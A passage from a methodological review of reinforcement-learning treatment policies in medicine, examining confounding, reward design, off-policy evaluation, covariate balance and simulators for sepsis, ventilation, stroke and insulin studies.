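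Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, likewise warn that small repeated rewards could outweigh the penalty for death. The most important of these is the reward for lowering noradrenaline. In earlier randomised trials, patients on vasopressin needed less noradrenaline, so this reward favours starting vasopressin even if the drug prevents no deaths. This may help explain why the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients.

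*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study of steroid doses, has a more careful design. It assigns a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, and adds at most 0.10 per step when the SOFA score falls. An equal rise later subtracts the same amount, so the reward does not keep growing when a patient's SOFA score goes up and down.

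The odds ratio of 0.81 is based on deaths, so a flawed reward cannot by itself explain it. But the result depended on how Kalimouttou and colleagues set up the learning, and it weakened under three alternatives that are not clearly less reasonable than the original choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they weighted the reward components equally or used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

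The Bottom Line also objects that the algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, did not penalize actions that clinicians never took in a given state. Gaps in the records are less common with two possible actions than with 25, but few doctors start vasopressin in patients on very little noradrenaline.

### Could confounding explain the vasopressin result?

The usual form of confounding by indication would make this rule look worse. Doctors give vasopressin to their sickest patients, so patients who received it, as the rule usually advised, should have died more often. Any bias in the rule's favor would have to come from elsewhere. For example, doctors may withhold a second vasopressor from a patient who is dying or has asked for limits on treatment. That patient then counts as untreated against the rule's advice, and dies. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest another possibility, that early vasopressin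 may be a sign of closer monitoring and more vigilant care.

The records also lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and culture results to the list of missing data. A team that gives the right antibiotic promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and the rule would then appear to produce the benefits of both.

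Among several checks, Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46, the minimum strength of a hidden factor that could explain the whole result. The E-value formula gives this figure if one first converts the odds ratio of 0.81 to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root, a standard step when deaths are common. The square root is 0.90, and its inverse, 1.11, yields an E-value of 1.46. The same calculation with the upper confidence limit of 0.91 yields 1.27, so a weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Closer monitoring or better antibiotic treatment could plausibly be that strong.

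Another check tested whether matching care predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, which no treatment should affect. It did not, with an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). This check could expose some errors in the analysis, but it would miss the most important bias. Sicker patients die more often, but their deaths should be no more likely to fall in odd-numbered blocks than in even-numbered ones.

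A more informative test used a dummy rule that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Matching this rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), so the method does not make every early-vasopressin rule appear beneficial. But if early vasopressin were broadly beneficial, matching this rule should also have been associated with lower mortality. Either the choice of patient and hour matters a great deal, or the reported association with lower mortality is fragile.

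Three other simple rules had worse mortality than the clinicians' practice. Under these rules, patients start vasopressin only when lactate is above 4, when noradrenaline is above 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low after 12 hours. Murray and colleagues consider these poor comparisons because current guidance supports starting earlier, and they propose thresholds such as lactate above 2 or noradrenaline above 0.25. The rules could also look harmful because patients who get vasopressin only at the higher thresholds are very ill.

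The result held up in patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and who received it. This makes it less likely that mildly ill patients who never needed the drug produced the whole effect. But the restriction selects patients partly by what happened after the decision to start early or wait. Among patients who did not get vasopressin early, it keeps those who received it later, often because they had got worse, and drops those who recovered without it. This selection alone could make starting early look better.

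Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than expected, because randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The gap is smaller than it looks, because 0.81 is an odds ratio. The square-root conversion gives a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies within the trials' interval. The trials also did not test this rule, so they do not confirm or refute it.

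Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. She took it as support for the existing advice to start vasopressin early. The article's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents the association as an effect. A 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, wrongly calls OVISS a prospective study of vasopressors and fluids. OVISS was retrospective and tested no fluid recommendations.

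### Ventilator settings

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Too much air or pressure can damage the lungs, while too little oxygen can damage every other organ. Doctors choose the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths (PEEP). If each setting had seven levels, there would be 343 combinations, so a learning algorithm would have data from few patients for many of them.

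The 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early study in which Prasad and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to take patients off the ventilator. They used data from MIMIC-III patients who had spent more than 24 hours on one. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether to continue or stop ventilation, and the reward penalised each additional hour of ventilation.

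*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) presents VentAI, a policy that chooses all three ventilator settings every four hours. The researchers trained it with Q-learning on 11,943 periods of ventilation and tested it on 25,086 more from a separate database. Its estimated return was 83.3 in the first dataset and 84.1 in the second, compared with 51.1 for standard care. VentAI chose small breaths about three times as often as doctors did and avoided oxygen levels above 55%.

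The preference for small breaths fits long-standing evidence that large ones injure the lungs, so some of the advice is medically plausible. The advice on oxygen is harder to interpret. A patient with failing lungs may need 80% oxygen to stay alive, so patients who receive less than 55% tend to be those who can manage on it. Their better survival is weak evidence of what would happen if a doctor turned down the oxygen for the others.

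*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023) describes a policy for ventilating patients as they wake from a general anaesthetic. The policy had a higher estimated reward than clinicians' decisions, and patients did worse the more their care departed from it. But anaesthetists change the settings when a patient runs into trouble, so the trouble may have caused the departure from the policy rather than resulted from it.

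Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, focused on ruling out bad ventilation policies. They evaluated policies across datasets to find those that generalised well, and restricted the recommendations to prevent potentially unsafe ones. These steps can expose a policy that has learned practices specific to one hospital, but not a bias common to all the hospitals in the test.

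Researchers in South Korea and the United States published VentPilot, the newest of these systems, in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. It learns ventilator settings from records and takes account of intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that the study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 for developing the system and, for validation, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic.

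Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. Studies usually count ventilator-free days over four weeks and give patients who die a score of zero, so the difference can reflect fewer deaths, earlier removal of the ventilator, or both. The researchers weighted the patients to make the comparison fairer. Using fitted Q-evaluation, they also estimated a higher return for the policy than for the clinicians, measured on the study's own reward scale rather than in days.

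Learning from doctors' preferences could make the advice more acceptable and keep it closer to settings that the records cover. But the system cannot learn from those preferences whether patients do better on the preferred settings. If intensivists favour treatment typical of an uncomplicated recovery, the policy may even match more of the treatment given to patients who were going to recover anyway.

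### If the policy were useless

A policy with no effect on patients can produce all of these advantages. For example, a ventilator policy might recommend moderate oxygen and pressure for everyone, while patients whose lungs are recovering average 22 ventilator-free days and the others average 8, whatever the settings. If recovering patients make up 70% of those whose care is close to the advice and 35% of the rest, the two groups average 17.8 and 12.9 days. This gap of 4.9 days comes entirely from the mix of patients, and it is almost exactly the gap the VentPilot study found in Seoul.

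Weighting would remove this gap if the records fully captured which patients were recovering. Explaining the gap would require a hidden imbalance of 35 percentage points after weighting, which would be large, though the smaller gap at Mayo Clinic would require only 22. Nonalgorithmic notes that statistical adjustment cannot guarantee that the records captured every important difference between patients.

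| System | Reported advantage | How a useless policy could show it | Most relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Lowest mortality where doses matched | Most vasopressor matches may be patients who needed none | Random doses gave a similar curve for a policy of the same type |
| OVISS | Odds ratio for death of 0.81 | Doctors withheld vasopressin from dying patients, or attentive teams started it early | A dummy rule that starts at two hours showed no benefit |
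| VentPilot | 5.0 and 3.1 more ventilator-free days | Recovering patients need settings close to the advice | Weighting for recorded differences, and a second hospital |

Of the three, OVISS gives the strongest reason to think that the association is not due only to easier patients, and the AI Clinician's mortality plot gives the weakest. OVISS is stronger because it tested a dummy rule and separately analyzed the patients for whom its own rule advised treatment.

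Comparing a learned policy with random ones is a useful minimum test, but a fairly easy one to pass, because random recommendations do not depend on how ill the patient is. A harder test would compare it with a policy that recommends for everyone the treatment doctors typically choose for patients who are recovering. If matching that policy were associated with as many extra ventilator-free days as matching the learned one, the learned policy's advantage would not be evidence of better treatment.

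Researchers outside intensive care have also found large differences of this kind and interpreted them cautiously. In *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* (2026), the cancer progressed in 14.8% of patients whose treatment agreed with a model and in 38.0% of the others. The paper warns that agreement may reflect the patient's preferences, general fitness or quality of care. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) acknowledges that patients whose care matched its policy may simply have been better managed.

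Collecting new data does not solve the problem if doctors still choose the treatment. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a 2026 protocol for an international study, describes a plan to run a system that recommends ventilator settings on live data and measure how much of the time doctors' settings match its advice. The study can show whether the system works with real equipment and how often doctors would have to change their settings to follow it. Comparing the outcomes of patients whose settings matched the advice more or less often would bring back the same bias.

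### What these studies are good for

Retrospective studies can reveal variation that doctors in any one hospital might not notice. In the OVISS records, clinicians gave vasopressin to 48% of patients at one Boston hospital and to 20% across 208 US hospitals. Clinicians in Pittsburgh started vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and those in California at 0.14. Differences in how sick patients were may explain some of this variation, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that doctors disagree about when to start the drug.

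Retrospective studies can also turn a vague question into one that a trial can answer. "Is vasopressin good for septic shock?" covers many possible strategies, whereas the OVISS rule specifies which patients should get the drug and when. The estimated benefit also helps researchers decide how large a trial should be. If mortality is 40% and the rule's true risk ratio is 0.90, the rule would lower mortality to 36%. A trial would need about 4,600 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. If confounding accounts for half of the apparent benefit, the trial would need roughly four times as many.

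Records can also show where a policy has too little support to justify a trial in its current form. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (2026), a review of pumps that support a failing heart, recommends that policies give no advice where the records have too few comparable decisions, and that researchers report the effective sample size with every value estimate. These rules come from other fields, and the review acknowledges that nobody has tested them for heart pumps. But a hospital deciding whether to test a policy would learn more from knowing that the policy's estimated value rests on an effective sample of 25 patients than from another estimate that it outperforms doctors.

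## Re-analyses of the reported gains

Researchers can check a reported gain by changing one part of the analysis, such as the reward, the comparison policies or the hospital, and seeing whether the gain remains. The most detailed check so far is Rhee's study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. The gain over doctors looked highly significant at first, but almost none of it remained by the end of the study.

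### Prognosis hidden in the reward

The patients came from a registry of 20 large referral hospitals in South Korea. Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithms, including conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, on 116,215 stroke admissions. None showed an improvement over the doctors, and implicit Q-learning scored below them. Rhee then trained the study's main algorithm, conservative Q-learning, on 44,894 patients admitted after Korean guidelines changed in 2018, and varied the reward.

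The most important of the study's 14 reward designs use the modified Rankin Scale, which grades disability after three months from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). The standard design gives each patient a score of minus the grade divided by six, then subtracts a further penalty for death and adds a bonus for a grade of 0 or 1. With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated that the policy would score 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

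Rhee next trained a separate model to predict each patient's three-month grade from 743 baseline characteristics, leaving out treatment. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted grades, so it favored a treatment only when a patient did better than expected. With the same correction for early worsening, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

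Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Suppose that mild strokes always end at grade 1 and severe strokes at grade 4, whichever of two drugs the patient takes, and that the two kinds of stroke are equally common. Doctors give drug A to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and drug B to the rest. The average grade is then 1.6 on A and 3.4 on B, although the drugs are equally good. A model that fully separates severity from treatment will find no difference between the drugs. If it removes only 95% of the 1.8-grade gap, drug A still seems better by 0.09 of a grade, so the learner prescribes A more widely. FQE is trained on the same reward and can repeat the mistake. The gain in the registry was only 0.06 of a grade, so this kind of error could produce all of it. If the reward is instead the difference between a patient's grade and the grade expected for their severity,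 every patient in the example scores zero, which leaves no gap to attribute to the drugs.

The gain's high E-value did not reveal this, because an E-value concerns factors missing from the analysis, and severity was in the records. The E-value is also calculated from the estimated gain, regardless of what the reward measures.

In an exact analysis, the correction would make no difference, because both policies start with the same patients and subtracting a number fixed at admission lowers both values equally. The gain could change only because the models had not fully separated severity from treatment, or because the learner found a different policy when retrained on the new reward. The prediction model used 743 characteristics, while the policy's state contained 421, so the correction may have removed differences in severity that the state left out. Such differences cause ordinary confounding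 by indication rather than a new kind of bias.

Rhee applied the corrections separately to find out which one mattered. The table shows the estimated gain over the doctors. The top-right figure follows from the effects Rhee reports.

| | Early worsening as recorded | Early worsening minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome as recorded | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Three-month outcome minus prediction | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

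Correcting only the three-month outcome for severity turned a significant gain into a significant loss (95% confidence interval −0.0111 to −0.0019). However, by the published definitions, the corrected reward also omits the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adjusting for severity. A test with one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients avoids this problem because both of its final rewards use only the disability grade. The gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) when Rhee subtracted the average grade from every patient's outcome, and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when Rhee instead subtracted each patient's predicted grade.

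The correction could also remove some real benefit, because baseline characteristics partly determine who gets which drug. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27% of a treatment's effect. When only the three-month outcome is corrected, allowing for a 27% loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to 0.0045, or about 0.03 of a grade. The study was too small to detect a benefit of that size reliably, so it does not show that the policy had no benefit.

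Some benefit remained in a simpler analysis without reinforcement learning. Rhee trained separate models of outcomes with and without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and compared their predictions. Correcting for prognosis removed 75% of the apparent benefit and left about 0.05 of a grade. But 90% of patients took a statin, so the predictions of how similar patients would do without one were often guesses. Among the 9,900 patients who had a reasonable chance of either taking or not taking a statin, the remaining benefit was about 0.02 of a grade.

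The estimated benefit was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and Rhee suggests this difference as a starting point for a trial. The reinforcement learning analysis showed a similar pattern when the outcome was disability, but not when it was another stroke. Hospitals whose doctors disagreed with the policy more often had seemed to have more to gain, but the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.03 after the correction.

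Rhee found that the learners' own values and the FQE estimates differed by a factor of 5 to 131, but this gap may be less serious than it looks. If the ratios compare gains, as Rhee's extrapolation to other studies suggests, they are large partly because the denominators are close to zero. The ratios do not apply to the AI Clinician, whose developers used weighted importance sampling instead.

The stroke registry is also an unusual test of sequential treatment. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the patient's recorded features stay the same, and the one new clinical measurement is missing for about 80% of patients. Treatment in these hospitals already follows guidelines closely, which leaves little to improve. Rhee tested the reward corrections with only one algorithm, and nobody has yet validated the resulting six-step checklist elsewhere. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical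 AI company. Other researchers need the registry's approval to rerun the analysis on its patients. These limits make the size of the effect hard to generalise, but the check is easy to repeat by subtracting each patient's expected outcome from the reward, retraining the policy and seeing whether the gain remains.

### Missing baselines

An easier check is to score some policies that no hospital would use. Luo and colleagues did this in *Position*, their 2024 reassessment of sepsis studies, and found that many earlier papers had not done so. They compared ten policies in 17,550 evaluations, using nine measures, three rewards, 13 groups of patients and five random seeds. Four policies came from reinforcement learning and one from a network trained to imitate clinicians. The other five were crude rules, such as random doses.

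The table shows some results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual result was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, without pessimism | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
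| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Neither drug | −4.58 | −1.55 |

Deep Q-learning beat clinicians on both estimators, but so did random doses. By the doubly robust estimate, all ten policies beat clinicians, and giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs came second. A paper that reported only the first row would omit these comparisons, which show that neither estimator could support a claim of better treatment on these data. The comparisons provide little information about deep Q-learning itself.

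The method that performed best also depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning was most often best with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning was most often best with a reward based only on survival. When the reward used organ-failure scores and lactate, imitating clinicians was best more often than any reinforcement learning method.

Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model of clinicians' behaviour. Importance sampling gives the most weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely under this model, and the model is often most wrong about those patients. Calibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, made the largest weights larger.

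Conservative Q-learning looked better in one subgroup, patients whose risk scores fell quickly but fluctuated. Its estimated value there was −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the clinicians. This is weak evidence for using it in such patients, because the estimate comes from the same importance sampling that favoured random doses overall, and nobody can know at the first decision that a patient's score will later fall quickly.

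### Too little coverage over long sequences

When researchers estimate a policy's value by reweighting past patients, they can check for *covariate balance*, meaning that the weights make differently treated patients comparable. After weighting, patients who received a high dose should resemble those who received a low dose in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis data, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 decisions. In patients held back for testing, weighting improved the typical balance for only the first two decisions, or the first four when the analysis was limited to the five fluid doses. After that, the weighted groups were less alike than the unweighted ones, and some weights led to numbers too large for the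 computer to store.

The usual remedies for extreme weights can hide this. For example, if clinicians chose each recorded dose with a probability of 0.2, a patient's weight is 5 after one decision, 25 after two and 125 after three. If an analyst caps weights at 100, everyone has a weight of 100 from the third decision onwards. Because these weights are equal, they no longer correct anything, but the balance looks no worse than before weighting. Dividing by the total weight has a similar effect when only one patient received each treatment sequence. Spear and colleagues therefore advise against using either method to check balance without knowing how much bias it adds.

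Their own measure has a problem after the first decision because it compares the current measurements of patients who received different sequences of doses, and earlier doses change those measurements. If the drugs work, the groups should differ even with perfect weights. A fairer check would compare patients who have had the same treatment so far and are about to receive different doses.

The results still support asking narrower questions. When Spear and colleagues limited the data to fluids and the first five decisions, weighting improved the balance at all five. A policy for the first 20 hours of fluid treatment would cover less than the AI Clinician, but the records could allow a better comparison.

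Varied treatment in the records is useful only if the variation has a detectable effect. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this with hourly data on 33,779 patients with sepsis. They trained 81 models to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the patient's state and the coming doses, some only the state, and some only the doses.

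Knowing the doses barely improved the predictions. Models trained with doses did about as well when Park and colleagues replaced the real doses with zeros or shuffled them between patients. A separate model could not predict the doctors' doses well from the patient's state, especially for fluids, so the doctors were not just following a fixed rule. Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses may have similar effects, or that unrecorded differences between patients matter more. They also acknowledge that a better model might make more use of the doses.

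However, prediction error is an insensitive measure of whether treatment matters. Suppose that half of patients receive a treatment that improves a severity score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Knowing who received it would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 0.1%, even though the treatment could be worth giving. The finding is more useful as a warning that, if the effect of a dose is this small compared with the effect of severe illness, a slight error in adjusting for illness can outweigh it, as may have happened in the stroke registry.

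### Moving a policy to another setting

A policy can also fail because the patients or the available measurements change. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) took the AI Clinician from intensive care to the emergency department, where many of the most important sepsis decisions are made, and asked whether the data collected there are adequate for such a model. Komorowski, who led the original project, was a co-author. A patient who has just arrived may have no lactate result and no record of earlier doses, and software that fills these gaps with typical values may place the patient in the wrong state.

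Changes in practice raise the same concern within one hospital system. Rhee trained a policy on stroke patients from before the 2018 guideline change and found that it matched doctors' choices in later patients 65.4% of the time. Rhee takes this as evidence that treatment had shifted, but the policy trained on the later patients matched doctors on 62% of acute decisions and 71% of discharge decisions, so the older policy did not clearly do worse. Comparing a policy moved to a new hospital or period with one trained there shows whether the move caused the disagreement.

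Before estimating a policy's value in a new setting, a hospital can count how many patients have the measurements the policy requires when the treatment decision is made, and how often its clinicians give the treatment the policy recommends. These checks put no patients at risk, and a low count on either would suggest that the estimate will be unreliable.

### Changing one measurement at a time

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) examined how a policy's recommendations change with a patient's measurements, whereas the failures so far concern a policy's estimated value. They took real patients from MIMIC-III, set lactate to each of 15 levels throughout the past 24 hours, and left everything else unchanged. They expected a sound policy to recommend more treatment as lactate rose, since guidelines use it to guide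 resuscitation.

As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, one model instead recommended about 15% less treatment, counting fluids and vasopressors together, though the amount partly recovered at the most extreme levels. This model was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to imitate clinicians using patients' measurements and previous doses. A second model, which used conservative Q-learning and was not given previous doses, recommended steadily more treatment as lactate rose, up to about 10% more.

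The first model had scored better on the standard measures. It matched clinicians' doses much more closely than the second did, and its FQE value was higher (65.3 against 63.4). Ren and Liao call the failure *toxic mimicry*. They suggest that the model had learned from patients whose lactate was very high because they were dying, and for whom staff had replaced treatment with comfort care. A model that copied this pattern could recommend less support for a patient who might still be saved.

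That explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao did not test it by identifying the comfort-care patients and retraining without them. Spear and colleagues say the usual version of this dataset already excludes palliative patients. If Ren and Liao kept that exclusion, the model had fewer such cases to copy. The lactate result also comes from one training run of each model, and they did not repeat the test on the newer MIMIC-IV records.

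The researchers repeated another test on the second set of records, in which blood pressure fell either alone or together with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. The first model again recommended less vasopressor when all three got worse than when only blood pressure did. This makes a chance result less likely, although both sets of records come from the same Boston hospital.

Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. The second model's doses moved in the direction that guidelines suggest, but the test does not show that the doses were the right size or that patients would live longer. Changing lactate alone can also create combinations rarely seen in real patients, such as extremely high lactate with otherwise normal measurements, because blood pressure, urine output and the response to the last dose would normally change too.

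## Tests on simulated patients

A simulator can reset a virtual patient, so researchers can estimate a policy's value from simulated records, run the policy on simulated patients and compare the two results. Few have done so. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from past healthcare data and found that only two used a simulator.

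How realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. A simulator used to predict how an insulin policy will affect people must respond to insulin much as people do. One used to test whether a learning method copes with irregular records only needs to produce such records and a known right answer.

### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

The most established medical simulator is UVA/Padova, which models type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. Its equations describe how glucose passes through the stomach, gut and blood and how insulin changes glucose levels. It also imitates the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026), the simulator's developers created 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children by drawing the equations' parameters from ranges that describe real patients. In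 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control, in which a program reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump.

*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (2020) describes that acceptance as limited to preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including artificial pancreas systems, new forms of insulin and glucose sensors. Developers can use the simulator in place of animal tests, but they still need a trial in people. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) notes that the simulator runs a full day of treatment in under two seconds, and warns that good results in it do not guarantee good results in patients. It recommends the simulator for testing extreme situations, checking that an algorithm is stable and ruling out poor designs.

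Some later work is less cautious. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tested an insulin controller on 20 virtual patients and cited the FDA's approval when describing the simulator as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". But the test used Simglucose, an open-source program that is based on the original simulator's equations and has 30 virtual patients instead of 300. The FDA's decision about the original is not evidence that every program derived from it is reliable.

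*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the early-morning rise in glucose (the dawn phenomenon), so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A controller trained on either version could learn to give the same insulin dose for both meals and score perfectly in simulation, yet give the wrong dose to a real patient who needs more insulin in the morning. The 2017 version added these rhythms, and its glucose curves over the day closely resemble those of real patients.

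### Simulators built from hospital records

Researchers have mostly built sepsis simulators from hospital records. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built *ICU-Sepsis* from the records of about 17,000 patients in the MIMIC-III database. It has 716 states and largely follows the design of the AI Clinician. The simulator's probabilities come from counting what happened to recorded patients. If 30 of 100 patients in one state moved to a second state after a certain dose, a virtual patient in the first state who receives that dose has a 30% chance of making the same move.

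If clinicians gave a dose fewer than 20 times in a state, there are too few cases to estimate its effects, so the simulator treats it as a random choice among the more common doses. An overdose that no doctor would give is therefore no more dangerous in the simulator, on average, than ordinary treatment. This helps explain why a policy that picks doses at random keeps 78% of virtual patients alive, compared with 88% for the best possible policy. Choudhary and colleagues designed the simulator for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

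An earlier sepsis simulator, GYMIC, also learned from MIMIC records. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (2021) reports that GYMIC overfits, reproducing accidental patterns in its training data.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tried to represent individual patients and irregular treatment times. They wrote rough equations for relationships doctors would expect, such as oxygen treatment raising blood oxygen. A neural network then adjusted these equations to fit one patient's record. The fitted model can predict that patient's condition after any length of time, so a policy may act after 20 minutes or three hours. They built 770 patient models this way from MIMIC-III, along with shared models for groups of similar patients and for each cohort.

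For one example patient, the prediction error was 0.31 with the patient's own model, 0.78 with the group model and 0.85 with the cohort model. If the error was normalised by the variance, as is usual, always predicting the patient's average would score 1, so the group and cohort models were only slightly better than that. The patient's own model did much better, but Wang and colleagues had fitted it to the whole record it was predicting. When they refitted it to only the first 70%, it still captured the main trends in the rest.

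These figures concern treatment that the patient actually received. If a patient never had noradrenaline, there are no data on how they would respond to it, so the simulated response must come from the rough equations or the network's extrapolation. Wang and colleagues say that MedGym is for comparing algorithms and is not a validated "digital twin" that can predict the effects of treatment.

MedGym judges policies by a version of the SOFA organ-failure score, which counts a higher vasopressor dose as a sign of worse circulation. A policy can therefore improve its score immediately by giving less of the drug. In real patients, blood pressure might then collapse, but MedGym's sepsis version records only six measurements, and blood pressure is not one of them. The harm would show up only if the model had learned that lactate, urine output or another recorded measurement gets worse in such cases.

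| Simulator | Source of the patient model | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova | Equations for glucose and insulin, calibrated on measurements in people | Preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments |
| ICU-Sepsis | Counts from MIMIC-III | Comparing learning algorithms |
| MedGym | Rough equations adjusted to individual records | Comparing algorithms, including when they choose to act |

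### How time windows confuse cause and effect

Nurses and doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for evenly spaced decisions. Researchers therefore use *temporal resampling*, or binning, in which they divide each record into windows, often four hours long, and summarise what happened in each. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies in their review used resampled data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated uneven gaps between visits as equal, and only one modelled the gaps.

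The simplest approach pairs a patient's average measurements in a time window with the treatment given in the same window. Tang and colleagues showed in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026 that this gives the learner information from after the treatment decision. Suppose two patients have a lactate of 4 at 08:00 and both receive fluid at 08:30. By 11:00, lactate has fallen to 2 in one and risen to 6 in the other. Their averages for the window are 3 and 5, so the computer puts them in different states when the fluid is given, although nobody at the bedside could have known then which patient would respond. A hospital using the policy at 08:00 cannot calculate these averages because the later measurements have not been taken.

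About 80% of the sepsis papers that Tang and colleagues checked contained this error, and correcting it changed the recommended treatment in nearly half of patient states. A policy that relies on future measurements cannot work at the bedside as it did in the data, though the changed recommendations do not show which version would save more patients.

Their remedy is to shift the pairing, so that the measurements from one window go with the treatment in the next. The learner then uses only information that was available before it had to choose. But the shift creates a different error when staff react to a measurement within the same window. The timeline shows a patient on an insulin infusion:

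```
04:00                   08:00                   12:00
|-----------a-----------|-----bc-------------d--|
        window 1                window 2

a  06:00  glucose 7 mmol/L
b  09:00  glucose 13 mmol/L (high)
c  09:14  nurse raises the insulin rate
d  11:30  glucose 8 mmol/L
```

| Pairing | State | Action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | Window 2, average glucose 10.5 | Insulin raised | The state includes the 11:30 reading, taken after the dose changed |
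| Shifted | Window 1, glucose 7 | Insulin raised | The 09:00 reading becomes part of the next state, so the high glucose seems to follow the insulin |

With the shifted pairing, the learner's data show a nurse raising insulin for a patient with normal glucose, whose average glucose then rises to 10.5. If the data contain many such cases, raising insulin will look useless or harmful.

Frost and colleagues measured how often time windows reverse the apparent order of cause and effect, using 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later. In another 2,049 cases, staff reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, typically 8 minutes later. Windows reversed the order in over 70% of these cases, and longer windows reversed more of them.

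The share is so high because the windows are much longer than the 14 minutes between a reading and the response. If a reading comes at a random moment in a one-hour window, the response falls in the same window 77% of the time, and in a four-hour window, 94% of the time. The share would fall below half only if the window were shorter than 28 minutes.

Averaging the data within each time window also loses information. A dangerously low glucose of 3 and a reading of 9 average to 6, which looks normal, so the emergency is missing from the learner's data. If staff change the insulin rate several times in a window, the learner receives only the average, which may be a rate nobody chose.

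### A simulated trial of time windows

To see how these distortions affect policies, Frost and colleagues ran an experiment on 30 virtual patients from an open-source version of UVA/Padova. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Each episode lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose became dangerously low or high. The reward depended on how safe the glucose level was, with a large penalty for ending early.

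To create records to learn from, they trained a program by ordinary trial and error in the simulator and stopped when it reached 70% to 80% of its best performance. The program served as a competent but imperfect stand-in for a clinician. It could change the insulin rate only at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and it generated 10 million steps of data.

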